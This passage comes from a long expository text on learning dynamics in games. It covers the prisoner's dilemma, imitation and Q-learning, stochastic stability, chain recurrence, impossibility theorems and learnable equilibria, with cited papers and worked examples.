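Defecting always gives a player a higher payoff: 5 instead of 3 if the other player cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. So (D, D) is a strict equilibrium and the game's only equilibrium, pure or mixed. Both players get more at (C, C), so (D, D) is not Pareto-efficient, while the other three profiles are.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher wanted to know whether people would learn to reach what is now called a Nash equilibrium. In early 1950 they had two colleagues play a prisoner's dilemma 100 times. Whether players who follow a fixed rule reach the equilibrium depends on how they learn the payoff from defecting.

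### Players who look for better replies

Suppose again that a fair coin picks one player to revise in each round, and that player switches if she strictly gains. If the row player revises first at (C, C), she defects, which raises her payoff by 2 and lowers the column player's by 3. When the coin picks the column player, she defects too, which raises her payoff by 1 and lowers the row player's by 4. Play reaches (D, D) after three rounds on average and stays there.

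When players choose best replies, mutual defection is the only recurrent class, whatever the timing of their revisions or the length of their memory. This is because defection is the best reply to every belief about the other player. Players who revise simultaneously go from (C, C) to (D, D) in one round. Mutual defection is also the only Nash equilibrium, and it has the lowest total payoff in the table.

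### Players who copy what worked

The imitators described in the first section copy the action with the highest average payoff in a sample of remembered rounds instead of looking for better replies, so any profile that fills the memory is absorbing. In Josephson and Matros's *Stochastic imitation in finite games* (2004), one player in each round comes from a row population and the other from a column population, and each learns from what members of her own population did and earned. If the sample is at most half the memory, play eventually reaches, with probability 1, a state where a single profile fills the memory.

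The prisoner's dilemma then has four absorbing states instead of one. (C, C) and (C, D) are both efficient, but neither is an equilibrium. At (C, C) both players get 3 forever, although either could get 5 by defecting. At (C, D) the row player gets 0 forever, although she could get 1 by defecting.

Imitators can learn to cooperate from a mixed record. Suppose they remember four rounds, two of mutual cooperation and two of mutual defection, and each player samples two of the four. A player who draws one of each kind sees that cooperating gave a payoff of 3 and defecting gave a payoff of 1, so she cooperates. She attributes the difference to her own action, although the other player's action caused it. If both players keep drawing samples like this, they eventually remember only cooperation, whereas if they keep drawing only rounds of defection, they eventually remember only defection.

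### How rare mistakes undo cooperation

Now suppose each player occasionally chooses an action at random. If the row player defects once by mistake when the memory contains only (C, C), she gets 5. Later row players who sample that round see that defection did better than cooperation, and they copy it. The column players have only cooperation to copy, so play can settle at (D, C). If a column player then defects once by mistake, that player gets 1 instead of 0, and play can move to (D, D).

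Returning to mutual cooperation is harder, because both players must cooperate by mistake in the same round. A player who does so alone at (D, D) gets 0 instead of 1, so nobody who also samples a defection will copy her. If the probability of a mistake is $\varepsilon$, mutual cooperation lasts for a time proportional to $1/\varepsilon$ and mutual defection for a time proportional to $1/\varepsilon^2$. As $\varepsilon$ goes to zero, so does the share of time spent away from (D, D), which makes mutual defection the only stochastically stable outcome.

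A set of profiles is closed under single better replies if any player who leaves it by changing only her own action loses payoff. The minimal sets of this kind are the sink equilibria of the preference graph drawn with arrows at ties. Josephson and Matros prove in general that if samples are large enough but no more than half the memory, imitators spend almost all their time at profiles in these minimal sets as mistakes become rare.

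The proof depends on how many mistakes each move takes:

- One mistake is enough to follow an arrow of the graph. The player who makes it is the only one with two actions to compare, and the new action has paid at least as much as the old one.
- Leaving a closed set takes at least two mistakes, because no arrow leads out of it.

Imitators don't know the payoff table, but their mistakes move them along its arrows until they reach a set that they cannot leave by a single mistake. If there are several minimal sets of this kind, they end up more often in those that take the fewest mistakes to reach.

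Mistakes can also favor the efficient outcome. In the stag hunt, imitators end up at (Stag, Stag), whereas Young's adaptive players end up at (Hare, Hare). Two simultaneous mistakes can take imitators from Hare to Stag, because hunters who catch a stag get 4 instead of 2. Starting from Stag, a hunter who catches a hare by mistake gets 3 instead of 4, so nobody has a reason to copy her.

Mistakes can even favour a trapped cycle over a strict equilibrium. Matros (2001), in *Stochastic Stability and Equilibrium Selection in Games*, a dissertation that includes an early version of the imitation paper, gives this game:

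| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **B** | 0, 0 | 3, 2 | 2, 3 |
| **C** | 0, 0 | 2, 3 | 3, 2 |

In each of the four bottom-right cells, one player wants to switch, but both players earn more than at the strict equilibrium (A, a). Two mistakes can take imitators from (A, a) into this block. If samples are large, leaving the block takes more than two mistakes, so play is almost always inside it. Within the block, the imitators stay at one cell until a mistake moves them to the next. Mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma is not a closed set, so it is not protected against mistakes in the way this block is.

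### Players who learn only from their own payoffs

Imitators can learn from what other members of their population earned. Sarin (1999), in *Simple play in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, considered players with even less information. They know which actions they have and keep a number for each, an assessment of what it pays. They always choose the action with the highest assessment, and then move that assessment towards the payoff they receive:

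$$\text{new assessment} = (1-\lambda)\times\text{old assessment} + \lambda\times\text{payoff}.$$

The assessment of the other action does not change. Let $\lambda$ be 1/2, and suppose that both players start with assessments of 1.9 for cooperation and 4 for defection. They defect twice and get 1 each time, so their assessment of defection falls to 2.5 and then to 1.75. This is below 1.9, so in the third round both cooperate and get 3. They then keep cooperating, and their assessment of cooperation rises toward 3. Cooperation is absorbing because their assessment of defection stays at 1.75, and they never learn that defecting would now pay 5.

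The outcome depends on both players switching at the same time. If the column player initially assesses defection at 5 instead of 4, she still defects when the row player first cooperates. The row player gets 0 and lowers her assessment of cooperation to 0.95. Defection always gives her at least 1, so she never cooperates again. Three rounds later the column player tries cooperation with the same result, and both defect forever.

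Unlike imitators, these players cannot stay at (C, D). The cooperator keeps getting 0, so her assessment of cooperation eventually falls below her assessment of defection.

### Experiments with the untried action

Q-learning, a widely used algorithm, also keeps a value for each action, but can add an estimate of future payoffs. *On Mechanism Underlying Algorithmic Collusion* (Xu and Zhao, 2024) studies Q-learners without memory of past rounds in a class of games that includes the prisoner's dilemma. If the players never experiment, play always settles at a profile in which both choose the same action, which can be mutual cooperation. If they keep choosing a random action with a small fixed probability, only mutual defection is stochastically stable.

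Cooperation may survive some experiments with defection, which helps explain why it can last a long time. In the first example, the cooperating pair's assessments of cooperation rise to about 3. If the row player then tries defection once, she gets 5 and her assessment of it rises from 1.75 to about 3.4. The column player's assessment of cooperation falls to 1.5, so both defect in the next round. The low payoff from mutual defection reduces both players' assessments of defection, and they go back to cooperating. But the row player now rates defection at about 2.2 instead of 1.75. If she tries it again after cooperation has recovered, she defects for long enough to push the column player's assessment of cooperation below 1, and the pair ends in mutual defection.

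Xu and Zhao conclude that such algorithms cooperate because they have not explored enough. Whether this holds depends on how they explore. Under Boltzmann exploration, an algorithm is less likely to try an action the further that action's value lies below the best one. This gap tends to be larger under mutual cooperation than under mutual defection, so exploration is less likely to end cooperation than defection. Dolgopolov (2024), in *Reinforcement learning in a prisoner's dilemma*, derives a formula that uses the learning rate and the payoffs to determine whether the algorithms end up cooperating or defecting as they stop exploring.

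Designers can also choose a learning rule that makes efficient outcomes stable. In *Distributed Learning in the Presence of Disturbances* (2016), each player keeps a reference action, a reference payoff and a mood. Only the action profiles with the highest total payoff are stochastically stable, whether or not they are equilibria, so in the prisoner's dilemma the stable profile is mutual cooperation.

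As the stag hunt section explained, an absorbing profile must be an equilibrium if players with better replies always have some chance of choosing one. A profile may have only one profitable deviation, so a learning rule that guarantees this chance in every game must be able to try any deviation that could be the only profitable one. Like imitators, players who rely on assessments fail this condition. In their case, a low payoff in the past can keep them from trying an action again.

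### Q-learners that remember the last round

If Q-learners can react to the previous round, cooperation may be an equilibrium of the repeated game. One strategy that can support it is win-stay, lose-shift, in which a player cooperates if both players chose the same action in the last round and defects otherwise. If both players use this strategy and one defects once, both defect in the next round and then return to cooperation. *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023) proves that a Q-learner playing against itself can learn this strategy.

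With the payoffs used here, a player who defects once against win-stay, lose-shift gains 2 immediately and loses 2 in the next round, so she would defect if she values the future even slightly less than the present. If mutual cooperation paid 4 instead of 3, she would gain 1 and lose 3. It would then be an equilibrium for both players to use win-stay, lose-shift if the discount factor $\delta$, the weight on the next round's payoff relative to this round's, is at least 1/3.

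Meylahn and Schäfer (2026), in *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners*, ask how much of the time such players cooperate if they never stop learning and exploring. No strategy is absorbing under these conditions. They prove that if the learning rate is low enough, play keeps returning to every pair of strategies that are each a best reply to something. They then estimate when win-stay, lose-shift is harder to leave than constant defection, by comparing how close the players' Q-values are to changing order. When exploration is rare, their condition becomes

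$$\delta > \frac{T+P-R-S}{R-P},$$

where $R$ is the payoff from mutual cooperation, $P$ from mutual defection, $T$ from defecting against a cooperator and $S$ from cooperating against a defector. With the payoffs used here the right-hand side is 1.5, so no discount factor is high enough. If $R$ is 4, it is 2/3, twice the discount factor needed for an equilibrium. With a 10% exploration rate it rises to about 0.85.

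Meylahn and Schäfer tested the condition in simulations with 13,680 combinations of payoffs and settings. The condition scored between 0.85 and 0.95 on a measure of accuracy where 1 is perfect and always predicting the same outcome scores at most 0.5.

Q-learners can also end in a cycle. *Algorithmic Cooperation* (Kasberger, Martin and colleagues, 2026) compares them with people in 12 versions of the repeated prisoner's dilemma. People cooperated more than algorithms with the standard settings did in all 12 versions, and significantly more in eight. Some algorithms learned to cooperate after mutual defection and defect otherwise. Two such players alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection. In the version where these outcomes pay 40 and 25, each player averages 32.5 per round.

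This cycle is inefficient, and it is not an equilibrium even of the repeated game. A player could defect in the cooperative rounds and get 50 instead of 40 without changing the opponent's behavior. The strategy disappeared when algorithms were rematched within larger groups.

High prices set by algorithms may not depend on punishing firms that undercut. In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (2026), trained Q-learners return to the same price cycle after any disturbance and do not punish a rival for cutting its price. Strategies that punish are possible in the same environment, but training did not produce them.

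### Equilibrium and efficiency are separate questions

These games include trapped outcomes of all four kinds: equilibria that are efficient, equilibria that are not, and efficient and inefficient outcomes that are not equilibria. "Equilibrium" here means an equilibrium of a single round, and "efficient" refers only to the players' own payoffs. The table includes Saran and Serrano's game with a strict equilibrium at (Û, R) and a separate cycle.

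| | Efficient | Inefficient |
|---|---|---|
| **Equilibrium** | (Stag, Stag); (Û, R) | (Hare, Hare); mutual defection |
| **Not an equilibrium** | Mutual cooperation among imitators; the cycles in Shapley's and Jordan's games | The zero-payoff cycle in the battle of the sexes; the cycle beside (Û, R) |

Whether a profile is an equilibrium and whether it is efficient are independent questions. Equilibrium depends on what each player could get by changing her own action, while efficiency also depends on outcomes that no player can reach alone. Suppose we subtract 4 from each player's payoff in the prisoner's dilemma whenever the other player cooperates. This changes none of the better replies, so better-reply players still end at mutual defection. But mutual defection now gives both players 1, the highest payoff in the table, while mutual cooperation gives them −1.

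An outcome can also become inefficient without changing at all, as Saran and Serrano's four-profile cycle does when their larger game adds (Û, R).

### Is a social trap a bad Nash equilibrium?

People often use "trap" informally for a situation that leaves everyone worse off and that nobody can escape alone. The Alignment Forum page *Moloch* calls such a situation "a bad Nash equilibrium. A trap." One of its examples is scientists who spend more and more time on grant applications to keep up with one another. They end up with no more money than before, and anyone who stops competing loses out.

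Mutual defection and (Hare, Hare) both fit this description, but they call for different remedies. Two hunters who agree to hunt stag have no reason to break the agreement once they trust each other, while two players who agree to cooperate in a single prisoner's dilemma still have a reason to defect. The scientists are like the players in the prisoner's dilemma because, according to the page, each would be tempted to break a joint promise to limit the time spent on applications.

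Defining a trap as a bad Nash equilibrium is too narrow, because some traps that leave everyone worse off are not Nash equilibria. One example is the irresponsible sink in Goemans and colleagues' game when there are more than two players. A player who became permanently responsible would benefit, but the others would carry on as before, so no player can end the trap alone. The sink is still not an equilibrium, because at every moment some player has a better reply.

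*Why Moloch is actually the God of Evolutionary Prisoner's Dilemmas*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, raises a different objection. Alexander's summaries describe a process in which competitors who sacrifice some value prosper and the rest die out. A prisoner's dilemma played once has no such process. The post proposes a large population of cooperators and defectors who meet at random and reproduce in proportion to their payoffs. If $x$ is the share of cooperators, a cooperator earns $3x$ on average and a defector earns $1+4x$ with the payoffs used here. The replicator dynamic then gives

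$$\dot x = x(1-x)\bigl(3x-(1+4x)\bigr) = -x(1-x)(1+x).$$

The share of cooperators falls to zero from any starting point below 1, but it stays at 1 if everyone cooperates at the start. Likewise, if the imitators all start out cooperating, they keep cooperating unless someone makes a mistake.

The objection is right that an equilibrium does not explain how people came to be in it. But the process the post describes ends at mutual defection, which is a bad Nash equilibrium, so the two accounts are compatible. Selection does not always lead to the worst outcome. In the stag hunt, if more than two-thirds of the population hunt stag, the same dynamic leads to everyone doing so. The post's author also acknowledges, in reply to a comment, that memory of past games or a spatial structure can allow cooperation to survive.

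## Learning over mixed strategies: whether any dynamic makes the two coincide

Players who adjust probabilities, instead of switching between whole actions, can come to rest at a mixed equilibrium. However, no rule in a broad class of rules for adjusting probabilities makes the equilibria and the trapped states coincide in every game. A single game with three actions per player is a counterexample for the whole class, although this result excludes less than it first seems to.

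### The replicator dynamic in the stag hunt

The best-known rule of this kind is the replicator dynamic, which favours actions that pay more than the player's average. If $x_{i,s}$ is the probability that player $i$ chooses action $s$, then

$$\dot x_{i,s} = x_{i,s}\bigl(u_i(s, x_{-i}) - u_i(x)\bigr).$$

In the stag hunt, let $x$ and $y$ be the probabilities that the row and column players choose Stag. Stag pays the row player $4y$ and Hare pays her $2+y$, so

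$$\dot x = x(1-x)(3y-2), \qquad \dot y = y(1-y)(3x-2).$$

The dynamic has five fixed points: the four pure profiles and the mixed equilibrium, where $x = y = 2/3$. Two of these, (Stag, Hare) and (Hare, Stag), are not Nash equilibria. They are fixed points only because an action with probability zero stays at probability zero, however high its payoff would be.

Play may leave a fixed point after the slightest disturbance, so the fixed points alone do not show where play ends. A set of mixed profiles is attracting if all play that starts in some region around it stays in that region and converges to the set. An attractor is an attracting set that contains no smaller attracting set. The stag hunt's two attractors are its two pure equilibria.

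### Chain recurrence

In games with more actions or players, paths can be chaotic and may never repeat exactly. The mathematician Charles Conley introduced a weaker notion of return, chain recurrence, in the 1970s. Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2018), in *From Nash Equilibria to Chain Recurrent Sets*, explain it in terms of rounding errors. Suppose a computer simulates play, and a prankster may alter the result slightly after each step. A profile is chain recurrent if the prankster can bring play back to it, however small the alterations have to be.

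Two profiles belong to the same chain component if play can get from each to the other with the help of arbitrarily small jumps. Conley proved that play from any starting point approaches the union of these components, called the chain recurrent set. He also proved that some function of the state falls along every path outside this set and is constant on each component. Unlike a recurrent class, a chain component may let play escape after a tiny jump. The closest counterpart of a recurrent class is therefore a component that play cannot leave even with the help of arbitrarily small jumps. In the stag hunt, each of the five fixed points is a chain component, but only the two pure equilibria are components of this kind, which matches the result for the four-state chain.

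Papadimitriou and Piliouras prove that in every potential game, the replicator's chain recurrent set is exactly its set of fixed points. They call these points equilibria, but some may not be Nash equilibria, as in the stag hunt. The result needs a proof because small jumps can sometimes make other points chain recurrent, even when every path converges to a fixed point. In an example of Conley's, every point on the edge of a square is fixed and every other point moves straight down. Small jumps can carry a point along the bottom edge, up one side and back to the top, so the whole square is chain recurrent.

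The potential prevents this. In the stag hunt its expected value is $P = xy + 2(1-x)(1-y)$, and

$$\dot P = x(1-x)(3y-2)^2 + y(1-y)(3x-2)^2,$$

which is positive except at the fixed points. The potential takes only four values at these points: 0, 2/3, 1 and 2. Pick any level between two of them. Play at or above that level rises clear of it within one unit of time, so sufficiently small jumps can never bring it back below. Other potential games may have infinitely many fixed points, but Papadimitriou and Piliouras use a theorem from calculus, Sard's theorem, to show that there are always levels in between.

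Matching pennies is the opposite extreme. If $x$ and $y$ are now the two players' probabilities of playing heads, the product $x(1-x)y(1-y)$ stays constant, and play circles the equilibrium on a closed path. Small jumps can move play from one path to the next, and so from any profile to any other. The chain recurrent set is therefore the whole space of mixed profiles, although the game has only one equilibrium. Papadimitriou and Piliouras prove that the chain recurrent set is also the whole space in every two-player zero-sum game with an equilibrium in which both players use all their actions.

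### A game that no continuous dynamic can solve

These mismatches might be peculiar to the replicator. Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2022), in *Nash, Conley, and Computation*, prove that in one game every dynamic has a mismatch. Their theorem makes few assumptions:

- The present mixed profile determines all future play, so the players use neither chance nor memory.
- Play depends continuously on its starting point.

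Even if players are not required to increase their payoffs and can know everyone else's payoffs, no dynamic has a chain recurrent set equal to the set of Nash equilibria in the following game, which Elon Kohlberg and Jean-François Mertens published in 1986.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 1, 1 | 0, −1 | −1, 1 |
| **B** | −1, 0 | 0, 0 | −1, 0 |
| **C** | 1, −1 | 0, −1 | −2, −2 |

For both players, A is always a best reply. B is also a best reply if the other player never chooses A, and C is also a best reply if the other player never chooses C. It follows that six profiles are pure equilibria, and that each is joined to the next by a line of equilibria in which one player mixes two actions:

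(A, A) – (A, C) – (B, C) – (B, B) – (C, B) – (C, A) – (A, A)

The game has no other equilibria, so its equilibria form a closed loop. All are weak, and only (A, A) is efficient.

This game causes no difficulty on pure profiles. If one player revises at a time and moves only for a strict gain, the six pure equilibria are absorbing, and play reaches one of them in a single move from any of the other three cells. The difficulty comes from the shape of the loop in the space of mixed profiles. The argument in continuous time can go as follows.

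1. Suppose that the chain recurrent set is exactly the loop. Conley showed that each connected piece of a chain recurrent set is one chain component, so the loop is the only component.
2. All play approaches the loop. After a long enough time, play from every starting point is inside a thin ring around it.
3. Each player's mixed strategies form a triangle, and pairs of them fill a four-dimensional solid without holes. A rubber band lying along the loop can therefore shrink to a point without leaving the solid.
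4. Let every position of the shrinking band follow the dynamic for the long time in step 2. All the positions are now inside the ring. The first position has only slid along the loop, so it still goes round once, while the last is still a single point. The band would thus have shrunk to a point inside the ring, which is impossible because the ring has a hole.

Milionis and colleagues use the Conley index, an algebraic description of such holes, and their version also covers play in discrete time. They also show that if the loop attracts all nearby play, some other starting points never lead to it.

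### What the theorem leaves open

The abstract of *Nash, Conley, and Computation* states a stronger result than the theorem proves, that some games have starting points from which no equilibrium is reached, whatever the dynamic. This stronger claim is false. Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026), two of whom also worked on the theorem, give a simple counterexample in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria*. A dynamic that picks one equilibrium of each game and moves straight towards it converges to an equilibrium from every starting point.

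In Kohlberg and Mertens's game, a dynamic that heads for (A, A) does not make the two sets equal. If play moves at a constant speed, it leaves every other equilibrium. If it stops at every equilibrium, a small jump can move it off (B, B), after which it travels to (A, A), and more small jumps can bring it back around the loop of equilibria. The profiles it passes through between (B, B) and (A, A) are then chain recurrent but are not equilibria. The theorem is about this kind of failure, not about whether play can reach an equilibrium.

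The game is also degenerate. A two-player game is non-degenerate if no mixed strategy has more pure best replies than the number of actions it uses, but here all three actions are best replies to the pure strategy B. Almost all games are non-degenerate and have finitely many isolated equilibria. For these games, Milionis and colleagues give a dynamic whose chain recurrent set is exactly the set of equilibria. It moves directly toward one of them, at a speed proportional to the players' total possible gain from best-replying. The speed is zero at every equilibrium, and because the equilibria are isolated, small jumps cannot connect them into a cycle.

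The impossibility holds for more games when equilibria are approximate. At an $\varepsilon$-equilibrium, no player can gain more than $\varepsilon$ by deviating alone. In Kohlberg and Mertens's game these profiles form a thick ring around the loop, and the same reasoning applies as long as the ring has a hole. With payoffs rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, the hole remains at $\varepsilon = 0.09$ and closes before 0.12. Small changes to the payoffs do not close it, so the result covers a whole region of games, including non-degenerate ones. But the result rules out only dynamics whose chain recurrent points are exactly the $\varepsilon$-equilibria. It does not rule out a dynamic that always ends at one exact equilibrium, so it leaves open whether players can learn to play approximately in equilibrium.

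The weakness of "head straight for an equilibrium" as a model of learning is that someone must already have found the equilibrium. Biggar and colleagues show that computing even one step of this dynamic is as hard as computing an equilibrium. Two points on a path determine a line, and a computer can quickly find any equilibrium on a given line. An efficient way to compute the step would therefore give an efficient way to find equilibria, which would prove that two classes of problems, P and PPAD, are the same. Whether they are is an open question. Biggar and colleagues conjecture that P and PPAD would also be the same if there were any dynamic that converges to equilibrium in all games and whose steps are easy to compute. This conjecture is unproved, and it is hard to prove because such a dynamic might take exponentially many steps and so would not directly provide a fast algorithm.

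### Chance and memory

Hart and Mas-Colell study a different obstacle, the limits on what players know. They call a rule uncoupled if each player's behaviour depends on her own payoffs but not on anyone else's. In 2003 they proved that no deterministic, memoryless, uncoupled dynamic in continuous time always converges to equilibrium, even in games with only one equilibrium. A rule that moves players straight towards an equilibrium is not uncoupled, because finding the direction requires everyone's payoffs.

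Hart and Mas-Colell (2006) show that uncoupled players can get close to equilibrium if they use chance and memory. Under the rule described in the section on matching pennies, the players' repeating patterns stay synchronized, so their payoffs can differ from those in equilibrium. Hart and Mas-Colell correct this by having players remember three copies of the pattern and sometimes repeat their last action before continuing. These delays are independent, so the patterns shift relative to one another. For any $\varepsilon > 0$ and any bound on the payoffs, a long enough memory makes the frequencies of the action profiles converge to an $\varepsilon$-equilibrium with probability 1.

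This does not contradict the impossibility theorem, because the state is a history instead of a mixed profile, and the next state depends partly on chance. The players' probabilities in each round do not converge either. Suppose every remembered round of matching pennies was (H, H). Under an uncoupled rule, the row player must act as she would in another game where her payoffs are the same but the column player always prefers heads. The only equilibrium of that game is (H, H), so she should almost certainly choose heads there, but only about half the time in matching pennies. Hart and Mas-Colell use this argument to show that no uncoupled rule with finite memory can make players' probabilities in each round converge to an approximate equilibrium in every game.

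Random search can also be very slow. In the version of matching pennies where (H, H) pays the row player 3, the probability that eight random rounds form a pattern that satisfies the original rule is 3 in 8,192. The probability that random play immediately repeats a particular eight-round pattern is 1 in 65,536.

### Paths on which satisfied players stay put

In *Paths to Equilibrium in Games*, Yongacoglu, Pavel and colleagues (2024) ask only whether a path to equilibrium exists. They consider satisficing paths, on which a player who is best-replying keeps her strategy, while the others may switch to any strategy. They prove that in every finite game, such a path leads from any mixed strategy profile to a Nash equilibrium in finitely many steps.

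At (H, H) in matching pennies, the row player is satisfied and the column player is not. If the column player switches to tails, she is satisfied and the row player has to move, as in the usual cycle. If she instead shows heads with probability 1/4, she could still do better with tails, and the row player could now do better with tails too. Since neither is satisfied, both may change at once and can move directly to the equilibrium.

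The general proof follows the same plan. The unsatisfied players change their strategies to make more players unsatisfied, until they cannot make any more unsatisfied. If nobody is satisfied, one joint move leads to an equilibrium. If some players are still satisfied, a continuity argument shows that the others can reach an equilibrium while the satisfied players keep their strategies.

This is compatible with the impossibility theorem because the path may jump, while the theorem concerns continuous play, and because the existence of a path does not mean that a rule will follow it. The players in the example cannot know that they should jump to 1/2. If they drew new probabilities at random from a continuous range, they would hit the exact equilibrium with probability zero, so practical algorithms look for approximate equilibria. The result also fails if players can use only pure actions.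 *Satisficing Paths to Equilibrium, Generalized Weakly Acyclic Games, and Learning* gives a game with one pure equilibrium and four profiles from which no satisficing path in pure actions reaches it.

### What regularised learning makes stable

Regularised learning is a family of rules that includes the replicator. Lampros Flokas, Angeliki Giannou and others showed in 2020 and 2021 that the only single profiles that are asymptotically stable under these rules are strict equilibria. A profile is asymptotically stable if play that starts close enough to it stays close and converges to it.

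Mixed equilibria fail to attract all nearby play because the change in a player's scores depends only on what the others do. A set of nearby starting scores can therefore change shape but keeps its volume, so it cannot shrink onto a point at which everyone mixes. At a weak pure equilibrium, the score of an alternative with the same payoff does not fall relative to the equilibrium strategy's, so nothing drives its probability back to zero.

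Victor Boone and Panayotis Mertikopoulos proved in 2023 that a product set of actions is stable and attracting under regularised learning exactly when it is closed under better replies. A set is closed in this sense when no arrow of the preference graph leaves it, including arrows that represent ties.

The condition is stricter than the one for curb sets. In Saran and Serrano's game with a strict equilibrium and a separate cycle, the block $\{M, D\} \times \{L, C\}$ is a curb set, but it is not stable and attracting because a row player at (M, L) gains by switching to U. The strict equilibrium is stable and attracting. In Matros's game from the previous section, both the strict equilibrium and the two-by-two block with higher payoffs meet the condition.

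### Do attractors match sink equilibria?

Some traps are not product sets, such as the six-profile cycle in Shapley's game. Biggar and Shames proved in 2023 that every attractor of the replicator dynamic contains a sink equilibrium, so a game has only finitely many attractors. They also conjectured that each attractor contains exactly one sink equilibrium and that each sink equilibrium lies in an attractor. If this were true, the preference graph would identify the possible long-run outcomes.

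Biggar and Papadimitriou disproved the conjecture in their 2025 paper. Their three-player example is built around a game in which each player chooses Yes or No, and everyone receives 1 if the number of players choosing Yes is odd and 0 if it is even. If all three choose No, any one of them can gain by switching to Yes. Everyone then receives 1, so play that moves along the preference graph stops there and can never go from three Noes to three Yeses.

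The replicator can get there with the help of small jumps. If all three players choose Yes with the same probability $w$, then

$$\dot w = w(1-w)(2w-1)^2.$$

This is never negative. Starting just above $w = 0$, the players raise their probabilities together and approach the mixed equilibrium at $w = 1/2$. From just above 1/2, they continue towards $w = 1$. An attracting set that contains three Noes must therefore also contain the mixed equilibrium and three Yeses.

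In the full example, two of the players have a third action. These extra actions let play return from the profiles with one Yes to the profile with three Noes, which then belongs to one sink equilibrium, while the profile with three Yeses belongs to another. The attractor that contains the first sink must also contain the second. Biggar and Papadimitriou call the profile with three Noes a local source because it lies in a sink equilibrium, but within a smaller part of the game every player gains by leaving it. An attractor can also contain two sinks in a two-player game, although the construction is longer.

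They also give a condition under which a sink equilibrium of a two-player game does determine an attractor. Look at every two-by-two block with exactly three of its four profiles in the sink, and let $w$ be the profile diagonally opposite the missing one. From $w$, each player can move to one of the other two profiles in the sink. If $g_1$ and $g_2$ are the players' gains from these moves, with losses counted as negative, the sink is pseudoconvex when

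$$g_1 + g_2 \le 0$$

in every such block. All the mixed profiles that give positive probability only to profiles in the sink then form an attractor. The proof shows that the total probability of the sink's profiles rises whenever it is already close to 1.

In Shapley's game, (Rock, Paper) is such a profile, with (Scissors, Scissors) as the missing corner. The row player gains 1 by moving to (Scissors, Paper), and the column player loses 1 by moving back to (Rock, Scissors), so the sum is zero. If draws give a slightly lower payoff than losses, so that no arrow leaves the cycle, the condition holds around the whole cycle. The condition is not necessary, because by Biggar and Papadimitriou's theorem on cycles, described earlier, this cycle would be an attractor even if the gains were unequal.

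An attractor can also be much larger than the set where play usually ends. Suppose the column player in matching pennies has a third action that is identical to tails for the row player but always pays the column player 0.1 less than tails. If she starts by using all three actions, the third dies out. But at (H, H) the third action pays her more than heads, so the preference graph has an arrow from (H, H) to the profile where she plays it, and the only attractor is the whole game. The attractor is this large because the definition requires all nearby play to converge, including play that starts without tails.

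### Learnable equilibria

An equilibrium that is unstable under the replicator dynamic may be stable under another dynamic. *A Note on Learnable Nash Equilibrium* (Du, 2026) studies this possibility in symmetric two-player games, where the state is the mix of actions in one population. A myopic adjustment dynamic changes the mix continuously, never in a direction that would lower the average payoff against the current population, and stays still at every Nash equilibrium. An equilibrium is learnable if it is asymptotically stable under at least one such dynamic.

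In generic games, an equilibrium is learnable exactly when its index is +1. Demichelis and Ritzberger proved in 2003 that learnable equilibria must have this index, and Du proves the converse, which Josef Hofbauer had announced in 2003 without publishing a proof. If all payoffs are positive, the index of an equilibrium that uses $k$ actions is

$$(-1)^{k-1}\,\mathrm{sign}(\det A_k),$$

where $A_k$ is the payoff table for those actions. Every index is +1 or −1 and they add up to +1, so slightly more than half of the equilibria are learnable. In the stag hunt, adding 1 to every payoff gives a determinant of $5 \times 3 - 1 \times 4 = 11$. The mixed equilibrium therefore has index −1 and is not learnable, while both pure equilibria are, including the inefficient one.

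If a game has only one equilibrium, that equilibrium has index +1, as in the unstable rock-paper-scissors game in which laboratory populations cycled. Du's proof shows how to construct a rule that leads to this equilibrium. Let $z_R$ and $z_P$ be the amounts by which the current payoffs to Rock and Paper exceed the payoff to Scissors. Near the equilibrium, the rule changes the share of Rock in proportion to $z_R - z_P$ and the share of Paper in proportion to $z_R + z_P$. This changes the average payoff against the present population in proportion to $z_R^2 + z_P^2$, which is never negative. With the payoffs from the experiment, the population converges to the equilibrium.

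But people have no obvious reason to play Rock less because Paper is doing well. The right rule also depends on the game, since another game may require the opposite adjustment. An equilibrium is learnable if some suitably chosen rule reaches it from nearby, which is a much weaker condition than having a single rule that works in every game.

The result also requires the game to be generic. In a game where two players each receive 2 if they choose the same one of three actions and 1 otherwise, the equilibrium in which both mix equally over all three actions has index +1, but any dynamic that raises the players' common payoff moves away from it. Du suggests that small changes in the payoffs would make this equilibrium learnable.

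### Is the dynamic at fault or the equilibrium?

In *Game Dynamics as the Meaning of a Game*, Papadimitriou and Piliouras treat non-convergence as a defect of the Nash equilibrium, whereas economists have often treated it as a defect of the learning rule. They propose defining a game's outcomes as the states to which play keeps returning even after small disturbances. By this standard, every mixed profile of matching pennies is an outcome, but the mixed equilibrium of a coordination game is not, because play reaches it only from special starting points.

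Since the full set of such states can be hard to find, they suggest using the sink equilibria of the preference graph, together with the probabilities of moving along its arrows. The sinks are easy to find from the payoff table, and adding a constant to a player's payoffs or multiplying them by a positive number doesn't change the sinks.

One drawback of the proposal is that the outcomes depend on the learning rule. In the game with three Noes and three Yeses, even the number of outcomes differs between the preference graph and the replicator. The proposal also makes a weaker prediction than the equilibrium in matching pennies, where it predicts only that any profile may occur, while the equilibrium correctly gives the long-run average. Papadimitriou and Piliouras reply that averages hide what players do, and compare this kind of convergence to saying that the moon converges to the earth.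 The comparison is fair for predicting the next round, but a player's long-run payoff depends on averages. Milionis and colleagues also object that small changes in the dynamic can greatly change the chain recurrent set, and they recommend a coarser description.

The impossibility theorem only weakly supports the case against Nash, because it concerns whether two sets match exactly, not whether players can reach an equilibrium. The conjecture about computation, if true, would be stronger evidence, because it would cover every convergent rule that players could compute. Hart and Mas-Colell's results already show that players who know only their own payoffs cannot always find an equilibrium without randomness or memory, but that they can find approximate equilibria when they have both.

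The Nash equilibrium also has a justification that does not depend on learning. If someone publicly predicted that two players would follow Shapley's cycle, the player about to lose could switch in advance, making the prediction false. A public prediction of a Nash equilibrium gives no player a reason to deviate from it. This argument applies to players who understand the game and the forecast, but it does not explain the behavior of players who only react to past payoffs.
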